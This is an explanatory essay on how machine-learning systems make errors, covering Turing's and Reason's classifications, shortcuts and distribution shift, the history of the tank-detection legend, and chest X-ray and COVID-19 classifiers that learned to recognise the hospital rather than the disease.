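# Why capable AI systems still make mistakes, and how their errors compare with people's

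## Two kinds of machine error, and how learning adds the second

Computer systems that learn from examples now sort email, read medical scans, answer questions, write software and drive cars. They are often good at this work, but they also make mistakes, sometimes in ways that surprise the people who built them. An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote by hand, whereas engineers set a learned system's behaviour by fitting it to data. A learned system can therefore run exactly as its engineers built it and still give a false answer, and its errors seldom come from a broken part. People who generalise from limited experience are in much the same position. So researchers ask how these errors arise, why tests miss them, and whether a person doing the same job would make fewer errors or just different ones.

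Many people still hold the older belief that computers do not make mistakes. On this view, if a gas bill is wrong, somebody entered the wrong reading or wrote a bad program, and the computer only followed its instructions.

### Turing's distinction

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, found this belief on a list of things that people thought machines would never do: be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, make mistakes. His first reply was half a joke. Suppose an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a man by typed questions alone, and sets them both sums. The machine's accuracy need not give it away, because a programmer can have it put in wrong answers on purpose. (In the specimen dialogue earlier in the paper, a witness adds 34,957 to 70,764 and after thirty seconds replies 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing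 makes no comment on this.)

Turing's serious reply was that the belief confuses two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* happens when the machine behaves as intended but its output is false. Philosophers tend to discuss idealised machines that never break down, which by definition cannot commit errors of functioning. The old belief is true to that extent, but these machines can still make errors of conclusion once somebody attaches a meaning to their output, for example by reading it as an equation. Turing's crudest example was a machine in perfect working order that types only "0 = 1".

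A programming bug is a little hard to classify. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) considers a short program for calculating factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24) in which the programmer has used addition instead of multiplication. The program returns 11 for the factorial of 4, although the computer has executed it faultlessly. The paper counts this as an error of design, which seems to fit Turing's definition, since he tied errors of functioning to physical faults. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) goes further and describes errors of conclusion in general as failures in a program's design. That looks too narrow for what Turing wrote, because his more interesting example requires no design failure.

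### Why induction sometimes goes wrong

Turing's example is a machine that draws conclusions by "scientific induction", that is, by generalising from particular cases. He said that we must expect such a method "to lead occasionally to erroneous results". He gave his reason a few paragraphs earlier, while discussing why people are so sure about what machines cannot do. A man who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each doing one narrow job, concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this with the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

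The children's conclusion is reasonable, given what they have heard. Every speaker they have met fits both "everybody speaks English" and "everybody round here speaks English", so more listening in the same village won't show them which rule is right. They would have to go somewhere like Calais, where people speak French. Any method that goes beyond its examples has to settle on one of the many rules that fit them, and that rule will sometimes fail elsewhere. A method that never went beyond its examples would avoid this kind of error, but it would be useless for new cases.

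Turing advised looking at a very large part of space and time before trusting a generalisation, which lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Near the end of the paper, he applied the same idea to machines that people would teach as they teach a child. He argued that learnt processes never give complete certainty, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

### What the argument from logic proves

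In a 1947 lecture included in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, Turing had already pleaded for some tolerance of error. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and near the end he took up an objection from mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Turing had proved a related result about machines in 1936.

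The machine version is easier to follow. Somebody could build a machine M to answer questions of the form "Will machine X ever answer 'Yes'?" Somebody could then build a second machine, D, which runs a copy of M on the question of whether D will ever answer "Yes", and then does the opposite. If M's verdict is no, D answers "Yes", and if M's verdict is yes, D never answers, so M is wrong in both cases. M can avoid a false verdict on D only by never giving one.

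In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that if users will not accept an occasional wrong result, any given machine will in some cases give no answer. Critics saw this as a limitation that mathematicians don't share, because a mathematician who gets stuck can look for a new method of proof. Turing had answered in the 1947 lecture that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Their colleagues overlook the blunder and give them another chance, but would probably not do the same for a machine. If people expect a machine to be infallible, he said, "it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems almost prove this, but they leave open how much intelligence a machine may display if nobody expects it to be infallible.

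In the 1948 report, Turing recounts that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a schoolboy, was supposedly asked for a sum like 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and wrote down 483 at once, because he saw that the numbers rise in equal steps and used a formula. Turing then imagines a set of exercises in which the first five are all of this kind and the sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The ninth number is 112 instead of 111. The same ability that made Gauss quick might well have led him to miss this and apply his formula, which gives 1,887, one less than the true sum. The duller children, adding one number at a time, would probably not have made that mistake.

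The proof shows only that for any one machine, and for questions of a certain kind, there is at least one question to which the machine gives a wrong answer or no answer. It doesn't show how often the machine will err, or whether it will ever err on a question anyone cares about, since D is constructed specifically to make M fail, and some other machine may get D right.

The proof also does not show that people do better. Turing observed in 1950 that the critics had only asserted that people are exempt, "without any sort of proof". The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued for this exemption at length. Copeland's commentary raises the difficulty that their argument, if sound, would rule out so many kinds of machine that it is hard to say what scientific account of the mind would remain. This does not refute them, but it makes their conclusion harder to accept.

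When a spam filter throws away a wedding invitation, the error comes from induction on limited evidence and has very little to do with Gödel's theorem. The theorem's trade-off between giving wrong answers and giving none does apply to systems that learn, and it comes up again when testers decide how to score a language model's guesses against its refusals to answer.

### Slips and mistakes in people

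The psychologist James Reason divided human error in a similar way. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he asks whether an intended action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the action went as planned but still missed its goal, the plan was inadequate, and Reason calls the error a mistake. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who carefully prescribes the standard dose, unaware that patients with kidney disease need a different one, has made a mistake.

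Slips could be matched with Turing's errors of functioning, and mistakes with his errors of conclusion. The second match is fairly good. On Reason's account, one way to make a mistake is to misapply a rule that normally works, which describes both Gauss's imagined blunder and a good many failures of learned systems. Reason also insists that human errors are not random, and that different people keep making errors in the same situations. In one of his examples, a children's game, the answers to a run of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The next question is what you call the white of an egg, and the vast majority of people say "yolk".

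Slips are a poorer match for errors of functioning. Turing had breakdowns in mind, but slips happen to healthy people. Reason traces them to the automatic habits that let people run downstairs without thinking about their feet. The human counterpart of a burnt-out valve would be more like a seizure. Reason's 1990 definition of error, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, seems to leave such events out, since it excludes failures due to "some chance agency". *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) also separates slips from breakdowns. It lists the programmer's slips, lapses and mistakes, then adds hardware failure, which the programmer cannot control, as a fourth kind of error.

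Reason sorts errors by what the person meant to do, and with a machine the intentions belong to its designers and users. A programmer's typing slip can become a bug that the computer executes perfectly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) applies the term "cognitive errors" to failures, such as overlooking a critical input, by AI systems that carry out tasks. It uses the term strictly as a category for analysis, without assuming a human-like mind. Reason's terms are probably safest for machines when used the same way, to describe how an output went wrong.

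### How a classifier learns, and what a test can show

A classifier is a learned system that sorts things into classes, and a spam filter is a familiar one. To build it, engineers collect perhaps 10,000 emails and have people label each one "spam" or "genuine". These are the training data. The engineers turn each message into numbers, say *x*₁ for how often the word "prize" occurs and *x*₂ for how often the recipient's name does. The classifier then computes

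score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

and files the message as spam if the score is above zero. The weights *w* and the constant *b* start out arbitrary. The training program goes through the labelled messages, compares each output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the output less wrong. After many rounds "prize" has a positive weight and the recipient's name a negative one, though nobody typed in either. Large neural networks follow the same principle with a far more tangled formula and up to billions of weights. Turing expected something like this: the teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

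Learning also changes what a tester can check. People normally specify an ordinary program before writing it, so a tester can check the finished program against the specification. As Buda and colleagues point out, a learned system's function emerges from the training data during training. The closest thing to a specification for the spam filter is a set of labelled emails.

So engineers set aside some of the labelled messages before training, say 1,000 of the 10,000, and afterwards count how many of these the filter gets wrong. If the count is 30, the filter's error rate on new messages from the same source is about 3 per cent, give or take one percentage point. This held-out test shows that the filter has done more than memorise its training data, but not how well it will do on messages from another source or whether it relies on sensible features of the messages.

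The total also doesn't show which messages a filter gets wrong. Two filters can each misclassify 30 of the 1,000 messages and disagree with each other on as many as 60. Buda and colleagues connect this with the "Rashomon effect", in which many models reach equal test scores but contradict one another on individual cases. The choice between two equally good filters can therefore determine whether a particular person's message is blocked.

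Four faults account for much of the gap between a good test score and poor results in use. In all four, the machine may be running exactly as its engineers built it.

*Overfitting* is learning coincidences in the training data as if they were general patterns. Suppose a commuter takes notes for ten mornings and concludes that trains are late on Tuesdays, on the second Thursday, and whenever a band plays on the platform. This rule fits all ten mornings but is useless for predicting delays the following week. The held-out test is meant to catch overfitting and usually does, provided that nobody keeps adjusting the system until it happens to pass.

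*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. A Londoner who has learned to look right before crossing the road will look the wrong way in Paris, where the nearest traffic comes from the left. A held-out test made up of more London streets would not reveal this problem.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but not in general. If a greengrocer always puts the ripe avocados in a blue crate, a shopper can find them by looking for the crate, without learning what a ripe avocado feels like. Researchers call such a rule a *shortcut*. In the best-known illustration, a neural network meant to detect tanks supposedly learned to detect the weather instead. Testing on held-out examples does not expose a shortcut either, because those examples come from the same source and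 contain the same correlation. A shortcut may do no harm for years, then cause errors when the system is used somewhere the correlation does not hold.

*Data leakage* means that a system gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose an online shop wants to predict which parcels will arrive late. It trains a model on last year's records but forgets to remove the column for refunds, which customers got because their parcels were late. The model looks nearly perfect in testing, but the refund column is still empty when a new parcel leaves the warehouse. Leakage makes the test score itself wrong, and it often begins with an ordinary human mistake in preparing the data.

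### What a fair comparison needs

None of this shows whether people would have done better, and a comparison can easily favor either side by accident. A fair comparison requires giving both the same task. A woman reading her own email knows whom she wrote to last week, but a filter that sees only the text of one message does not. Testing her on strangers' emails would show how well people judge text, which is worth knowing, but not how well she sorts her own email.

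People and machines should also be compared under the same conditions, with equal time, the same chance to check an answer, and cases of equal difficulty. Reason mentions British studies of trains that passed a red signal, which traced a very large proportion of the incidents to a small number of signals. The position and visibility of those signals were probably more to blame than careless drivers. A comparison of two groups of drivers that ignored their routes might therefore have measured differences between the signals rather than the drivers. Preparation matters as well. In 1947 Turing, arguing for fair play for machines, pointed out that a human mathematician has had a long training, and that examiners should not expect a machine to manage without the equivalent.

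There also has to be a right answer that both sides have reason to trust. The labels usually come from people, who make mistakes, and when a label is wrong, a correct answer from the machine counts as an error. If the labels come from the same people the machine is being compared with, those people will score well because they are being measured against their own answers. Sometimes the standard itself is in dispute. Buda and colleagues describe a system that sorts faces by gender traits and classes a man with feminine features as female. That answer is false, even though the system did what its designers asked.

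Finally, errors differ in how much harm they do. Reason warns against judging the size of a blunder by its consequences. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same sort of slip at the controls of a nuclear reactor can help cause a disaster. Testers therefore have to judge severity in the setting where the system will work. A filter that lets through 28 advertisements and throws away two genuine letters has made 30 errors, and so has one that lets through two advertisements and throws away 28 letters. Before adding up the errors of two filters, or of a filter and a person, someone has to decide how many advertisements let through are as bad as one lost letter, and the people who receive the letters may not agree on the number.

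## The neural network said to have detected the weather instead of tanks

People who teach machine learning often explain shortcuts with a story about the US Army. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, published a version of it in their 1992 article "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". In their version, set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s and 1960s, the army wanted a machine to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then with tanks sticking out from behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It did well, even on pictures from both sets that they had kept out of the training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Somebody eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed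 the wood without tanks on a cloudy day and with tanks on a sunny one. The network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

The Dreyfuses called this a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman looked for the story's origin and noticed that Dreyfus had dropped the words "the legend of" from the book's version, so anyone who read only the book would have taken the story as fact.

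The writer Gwern Branwen also spent years looking for an original source for the story. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collects more than twenty versions and concludes that the failure probably never happened.

### How the versions disagree

The Dreyfuses mention early perceptrons, which puts the story around 1960. Neil Fraser, who told it on a web page in 1998, set it in the 1980s, and in a 2002 lecture at Rice University it takes place during the 1991 Gulf War. Most tellers attribute the project to the US military, but in Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook NATO researchers are trying to distinguish their own tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks. Depending on the version, the photographs were taken from the ground, from the air or by satellite. In one version they show real tanks and plywood cut-outs.

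People who say the network detected the weather disagree about what the weather was. The Dreyfuses said the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while Fraser said it was cloudy. Blay Whitby, in a 2012 introduction to AI, attributed the result to the angle of the shadows. He said the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch to photograph the scenes without tanks.

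Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who knew the perceptron work well, told a version without the weather in a 2011 recording. He said that a perceptron had correctly sorted every picture in a set of forest scenes by whether it contained camouflaged tanks. A few hours later, the researchers were embarrassed to find that somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was only measuring the total light.

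Minsky told the tank story right after one about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that in one lower corner of the page (he wavers between left and right), one set had single whole notes, while the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and agreed that this was how the machine told them apart. As Branwen points out, Minsky could say whose machine that was and how he had found the trick. He placed the tank story only at "one of our research institutions".

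The versions differ just as much in how the fault is discovered. In the Dreyfuses' version, the researchers find it with extra photographs of their own, and in Fraser's, the Pentagon finds it by commissioning a new set of photographs. In Rugg's, the network fails at a demonstration for the military, and in the Rice lecture, robot tanks shoot at everything or at nothing.

True stories also pick up wrong details, so the contradictions alone don't show that nothing happened. The missing source is a bigger problem. Branwen found that writers who cite anybody cite somebody recent, often Dreyfus, and those citations lead no further back. Kaufman doubted the story partly because nobody from such a project had come forward to set the record straight. He had also assumed that the events could only have taken place five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that point in 2017 after a reader showed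 him a paper from 1964. Another reader, in the comments under *Detecting Tanks*, recalled a PhD supervisor who seemed to have more direct knowledge, but nobody replied there when someone asked where and when it had happened.

### What the records show

Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, described a real project in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). They applied a two-level classifier to the detection of complex targets in aerial photographs. At the first level, many small units each made a decision about one area of the image. The second level combined these into a decision about the whole image.

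Kanal described the work in a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes. The units resembled those of a perceptron, but the team calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of correcting them through repeated training. One project was to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough that the army agency funding it decided to classify the final reports, so the team could not publish the results. The army then gave the money it had promised the team to a group working on optical methods. Kanal was describing his own work and may have remembered it favourably, but Branwen found no mention of a failure in the foreword or the 1964 paper.

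The other piece of evidence is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent in February 2013 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the tank story in 2008. Fredkin said the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker explained how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. At the end, Fredkin said the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

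Fredkin did not say that anybody had checked, and no record shows that he was right. Branwen infers from this that no proof ever turned up, because Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would have heard. That inference is a little weak. If the talk was about the Philco work, Fredkin might never have heard the results, because the army classified them.

The idea that Fredkin was listening to someone from Philco is also only an inference, since his email names no speaker or company. The date and subject fit, and Branwen notes that the number of images in the 1964 paper roughly matches the number in the legend. But "random net" sounds more like an ordinary perceptron, with its randomly wired connections, than like a classifier whose weights came from statistics.

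Philco also had rivals. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) describes briefings that March on two learning machines that their developers were applying to photographic interpretation. In the *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor whose name is still blacked out reported testing a learning program on pictures of aircraft, bridges, road intersections and "tanks". These may well have been storage tanks, which are common in aerial photographs.

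Branwen argues that if the story came from some other army program, that program would have left reports, and the government would have declassified them by now. But the CIA released the 1966 report only in 2005, which suggests that such records can stay unavailable to the public for decades.

### How a question could become a failure

In Branwen's reconstruction, Kanal or Randall gives a talk and Fredkin asks his question. Nobody in the room can tell on the spot whether he is right. Somebody in the audience thinks it an excellent criticism and repeats it to colleagues, and after a few retellings people describe the possible flaw as a real one. The army has classified the results, so nobody contradicts the rumour. Fredkin's question did not explain how the researchers found out about the flaw, so each teller has to make that part up. One of these versions reaches Hubert Dreyfus, by then a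 well-known critic of AI, and after 1992 people copy his version.

This would explain why the punchline stays the same while the rest of the story changes. A similar change can be traced from its source in a recent case. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They made it bad on purpose, to test whether people could spot the fault with the help of a new tool for explaining a classifier's outputs. About a year later, in June 2017, a writer named Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was presenting it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

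Branwen's reconstruction overstates one point, that the classification and the loss of funding killed the Philco team's progress entirely. Kanal and Randall could still argue for their approach in public, even if they couldn't give the classified results. In 1968 they and their colleague T. J. Harley published a paper on automatic screening of images, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in his collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

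The best evidence against a failure at Philco is that Kanal and Randall put each image through a *Laplacian* filter before classifying it. In its simplest form, this filter takes each point of the picture, adds up the brightness of its four neighbours, and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself. In an even patch where every point has brightness 50, the result is 200 − 200 = 0. On a brighter day every point might have brightness 80, but the result is still 320 − 320 = 0. If one neighbour is part of a tank's edge and has brightness 90 while the other points stay at 50, the result is 240 − 200 = 40, and adding 30 to every point in the picture leaves it at 40. The filter therefore keeps edges and removes the overall level of light. The Philco engineers knew this, as Branwen shows by quoting a 1962 study, co-written by Kanal, in which the operation is said to eliminate "absolute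 brightness scale".

A classifier that received only these filtered images could hardly have worked by measuring total light, as Fredkin suggested and as Minsky's version requires. The Dreyfuses' version is harder to exclude, because shadows have edges too and the filter would keep them. Strong sunlight also increases the contrast between neighbouring points, unlike a uniform increase in brightness. Branwen replies that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar, possibly controlled, lighting, and from too low an altitude for clouds to appear in them. That makes the shadow version unlikely as well, though this evidence is weaker because the lighting in old photographs is hard to judge. The failure therefore very probably did not happen at Philco. Nobody can rule out that it happened to another team, but there is no positive evidence that it did.

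### Why the held-out test would not have caught it

The story may not have happened, but it could, and the numbers in Fraser's version make that easy to check. Researchers take 100 photographs with tanks, all dark, and 100 without tanks, all bright. They train the network on 50 of each and lock the rest in a vault. Suppose the network learns the rule "if the picture is dark, answer tank". Someone then takes 100 new photographs, half of them with tanks, in weather unrelated to whether a tank is present.

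| Rule | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer "tank" if the picture is dark | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "tank" if there is a tank | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The brightness rule gets about 50 per cent of the new pictures right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Of the 50 pictures with tanks, about 25 are dark, and the rule gets these right and the rest wrong. Of the 50 without tanks, it gets only the bright ones right, which is again about 25.

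The two rules give the same answer on all of the first 200 photographs, so no test that uses only those photographs can distinguish them. A million photographs taken the same way would not help either.

If ten of the 100 tank pictures had been sunny, the brightness rule would have scored 95 per cent on the whole collection, and all ten of its errors would have been tanks in sunshine. The training program could then have improved the score by finding a better rule, and a person reading through the errors would have had a good clue that the network was relying on brightness.

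In some incorrect versions of the story, the network already fails on the photographs that the researchers held back. As Branwen points out, that would be overfitting, which is a different fault.

The Dreyfuses argued more broadly that a network will share our sense of a reasonable generalisation only if it shares the brain's size, structure and initial connections and has had a human upbringing. When an intelligence test asks people to continue a sequence of numbers, most agree on which continuation is reasonable, although many are possible. The Dreyfuses argued that a network which gives an unexpected answer may have been following a different definition of "reasonable" all along.

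The first half of this is right, and it applies to people too. A person who saw the 100 training photographs marked only "A" and "B" might well sort them by brightness, because it is the easiest difference to see. People avoid the mistake when told that the pictures are about tanks, because they already know what a tank is. The second half seems too strong. Branwen describes a 2017 test in which Ryan Henderson and Rasmus Rothe covered parts of a picture of a tank and fed it to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Covering the treads changed the result, while covering the sky made little difference. The network was able to do this without an upbringing because its training covered far more than two afternoons' worth of photographs.

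### Insects and bubbles

Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who described making the same sort of mistake. Dietterich wanted a classifier that could identify 54 classes of insect. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes with one class to a box. He hired students to photograph them, and the students naturally worked through one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days.

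The trained classifier was surprisingly good. Then the team made a *saliency map*, an image that marks which parts of a photograph most affected the classifier's answer. The map showed that the classifier based its answers on the pattern of bubbles rather than on the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

He advised always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had taken vials from all 54 boxes in a shuffled order, each day's bubbles would have appeared around many kinds of insect and been nearly useless as a clue. The shuffle would have broken any link between the class of insect and the light in the room, the position of the camera, or the student on duty. The equivalent for the tank photographs would have been to toss a coin each morning to decide whether the tanks went out.

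The saliency map was also useful because it exposed the fault without any new photographs, which an accuracy score from the original collection could not have done. But somebody had to decide to look at the map, and people have little reason to do that when a classifier performs surprisingly well.

### Whether people should go on telling the story

Branwen thinks that people should stop telling the story. A legend doesn't show how common or serious the problem is, and it doesn't help researchers who need real faulty classifiers to test their tools on. He also fears that it makes people complacent. The network in the story is a toy, and its failure is funny and easy to diagnose once somebody compares the photographs. Modern networks work well enough for people to deploy them, and their failures can be much harder to understand.

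Branwen also thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now commonly adjust images to a standard brightness, and brighten, darken and crop copies of them at random during training, which makes brightness a poor clue. They usually start with a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures. A failure exactly like the one in the story is therefore unlikely today. He worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal very well, a problem that no improvement in the data would fix.

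Branwen's case is weaker for shortcuts in general. He cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. A car classifier's score fell from 57 to 36 per cent. Branwen finds this somewhat reassuring, since the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. But it had also lost more than a third of its score, and its builders would not have discovered this by testing it on their own collection. He also argues that the problem limits itself because each error becomes a new training example, but that happens only if somebody notices the error and records the right answer. Finally, he asks why people don't offer real cases instead of a fiction if the problem is so common. Researchers have now documented failures of this kind in chest X-ray classifiers.

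Fraser took the opposite view when he wrote that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". He has a point, because the arithmetic of the 200 photographs is the same whether or not anybody took them. A teacher can present the story as a made-up example without losing anything, but cannot use it as evidence that such failures happen or that the army was foolish.

Dietterich's experience complicates both sides' arguments. His mistake was real, so the legend's lesson was true, but knowing the legend did not stop him from photographing his insects one box at a time. His own account would probably help a student more than the legend, because it is true and includes a remedy. Branwen also gives a real example involving tanks. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. In battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead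 of German ones, apparently because they had learned to recognise the fuel.

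## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

A failure much like the one in the tank story did happen with chest X-ray classifiers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia. The networks did well on new images from the hospitals that had supplied their training data, but often did worse on images from elsewhere. When the team trained a network on images from two hospitals, part of its success seems to have come from recognising which hospital had taken each image.

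The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They labelled each image as positive or negative for pneumonia based on a radiologist's existing report. Software searched the NIH and Mount Sinai reports, and people read the Indiana ones.

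By this measure 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The Mount Sinai figure was higher partly because most of its images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software also counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

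The team used DenseNet-121, a standard image network. Researchers still train it on the same NIH collection, as in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). The team scored each network by its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

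| Trained on | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC in Indiana | AUC on Mount Sinai and NIH pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Every score comes from images that the team kept out of training, so overfitting doesn't explain the differences. The Mount Sinai network dropped from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images, and the NIH network dropped from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop. Shortcuts may also not account for all of the loss, because the hospitals differed in what counted as pneumonia. A network could score lower at NIH because it followed Mount Sinai's looser definition.

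The 0.931 in the table is odd because the network trained on both hospitals' images scored higher on the pooled images than on either hospital's alone. An average of the two separate scores would lie between 0.733 and 0.805.

### How to score 0.79 without looking at the lungs

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 340 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies another 1,000, of which 10 do. A rule gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. Calculating the rule's AUC involves pairing each of the 350 pneumonia images with each of the 1,650 others, which makes 577,500 pairs.

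- In 340 × 990 = 336,600 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 660 = 6,600 pairs, the sick patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so the rule gets them the wrong way round.
- In the other 234,300 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score. A tie counts as half.

The AUC is therefore (336,600 + 117,150) / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The rule can't help a doctor at hospital A tell which of her 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

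Such a rule scored 0.861 when Zech and colleagues tried it on their own pooled test images. The score is higher than 0.79 mainly because NIH supplied most of the healthy patients, so more of the pairs consisted of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH.

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is no worse than its scores of 0.805 and 0.733 within each of the other two hospitals. Its score on the pooled images from those two hospitals was higher, at 0.931, because it benefited from the difference between them, which could not help in Indiana. The paper treats the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as a failure to generalise, which is a little harsh. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.931 would have expected much better performance than the network achieved in Indiana.

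### Evidence that the networks used the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. To check whether this was possible, the team trained a separate network to name the hospital system. It was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH test images, 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6 per cent of those from Indiana.

One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The classifier could have identified the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, they found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression probably leave traces throughout the image.

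The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable scans taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent), so the department was a usable clue too. The two departments had bought machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images in inverted colours, with air white instead of black. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

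None of this proves that the pneumonia networks used the hospital to make their predictions, since a network may be able to detect which hospital an X-ray came from without relying on it. To test this, the team built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the team varied only how many of those pneumonia patients came from each hospital.

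| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. As the rates moved apart, it did better at home and worse in Indiana. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the hospitals, scanners and network design stayed the same throughout. The Indiana figures are imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.73), so the size of the drop there is uncertain. But in all four collections with unequal rates, the gap between home and Indiana is too large to be due to chance.

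### COVID-19 and the perfect clue

In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong clue to pneumonia. In many of the datasets assembled in early 2020 to train COVID-19 detectors, the source was a perfect clue, because all the positive images came from one place and all the negative ones from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a collection of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their 408 COVID-19-positive images came from an online repository whose organisers had gathered them from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech's team had used. Any feature that distinguished a journal figure from an NIH file, such as an arrow pointing to an area of interest, therefore also distinguished the positive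 images from the negative ones.

DeGrave and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from this collection, but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks had lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The team then trained on the Spanish images instead, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from one region. The drop was larger, from 0.995 on the Spanish images to 0.70 on the original collection. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate archives, which different sets of hospitals had filled at different times.

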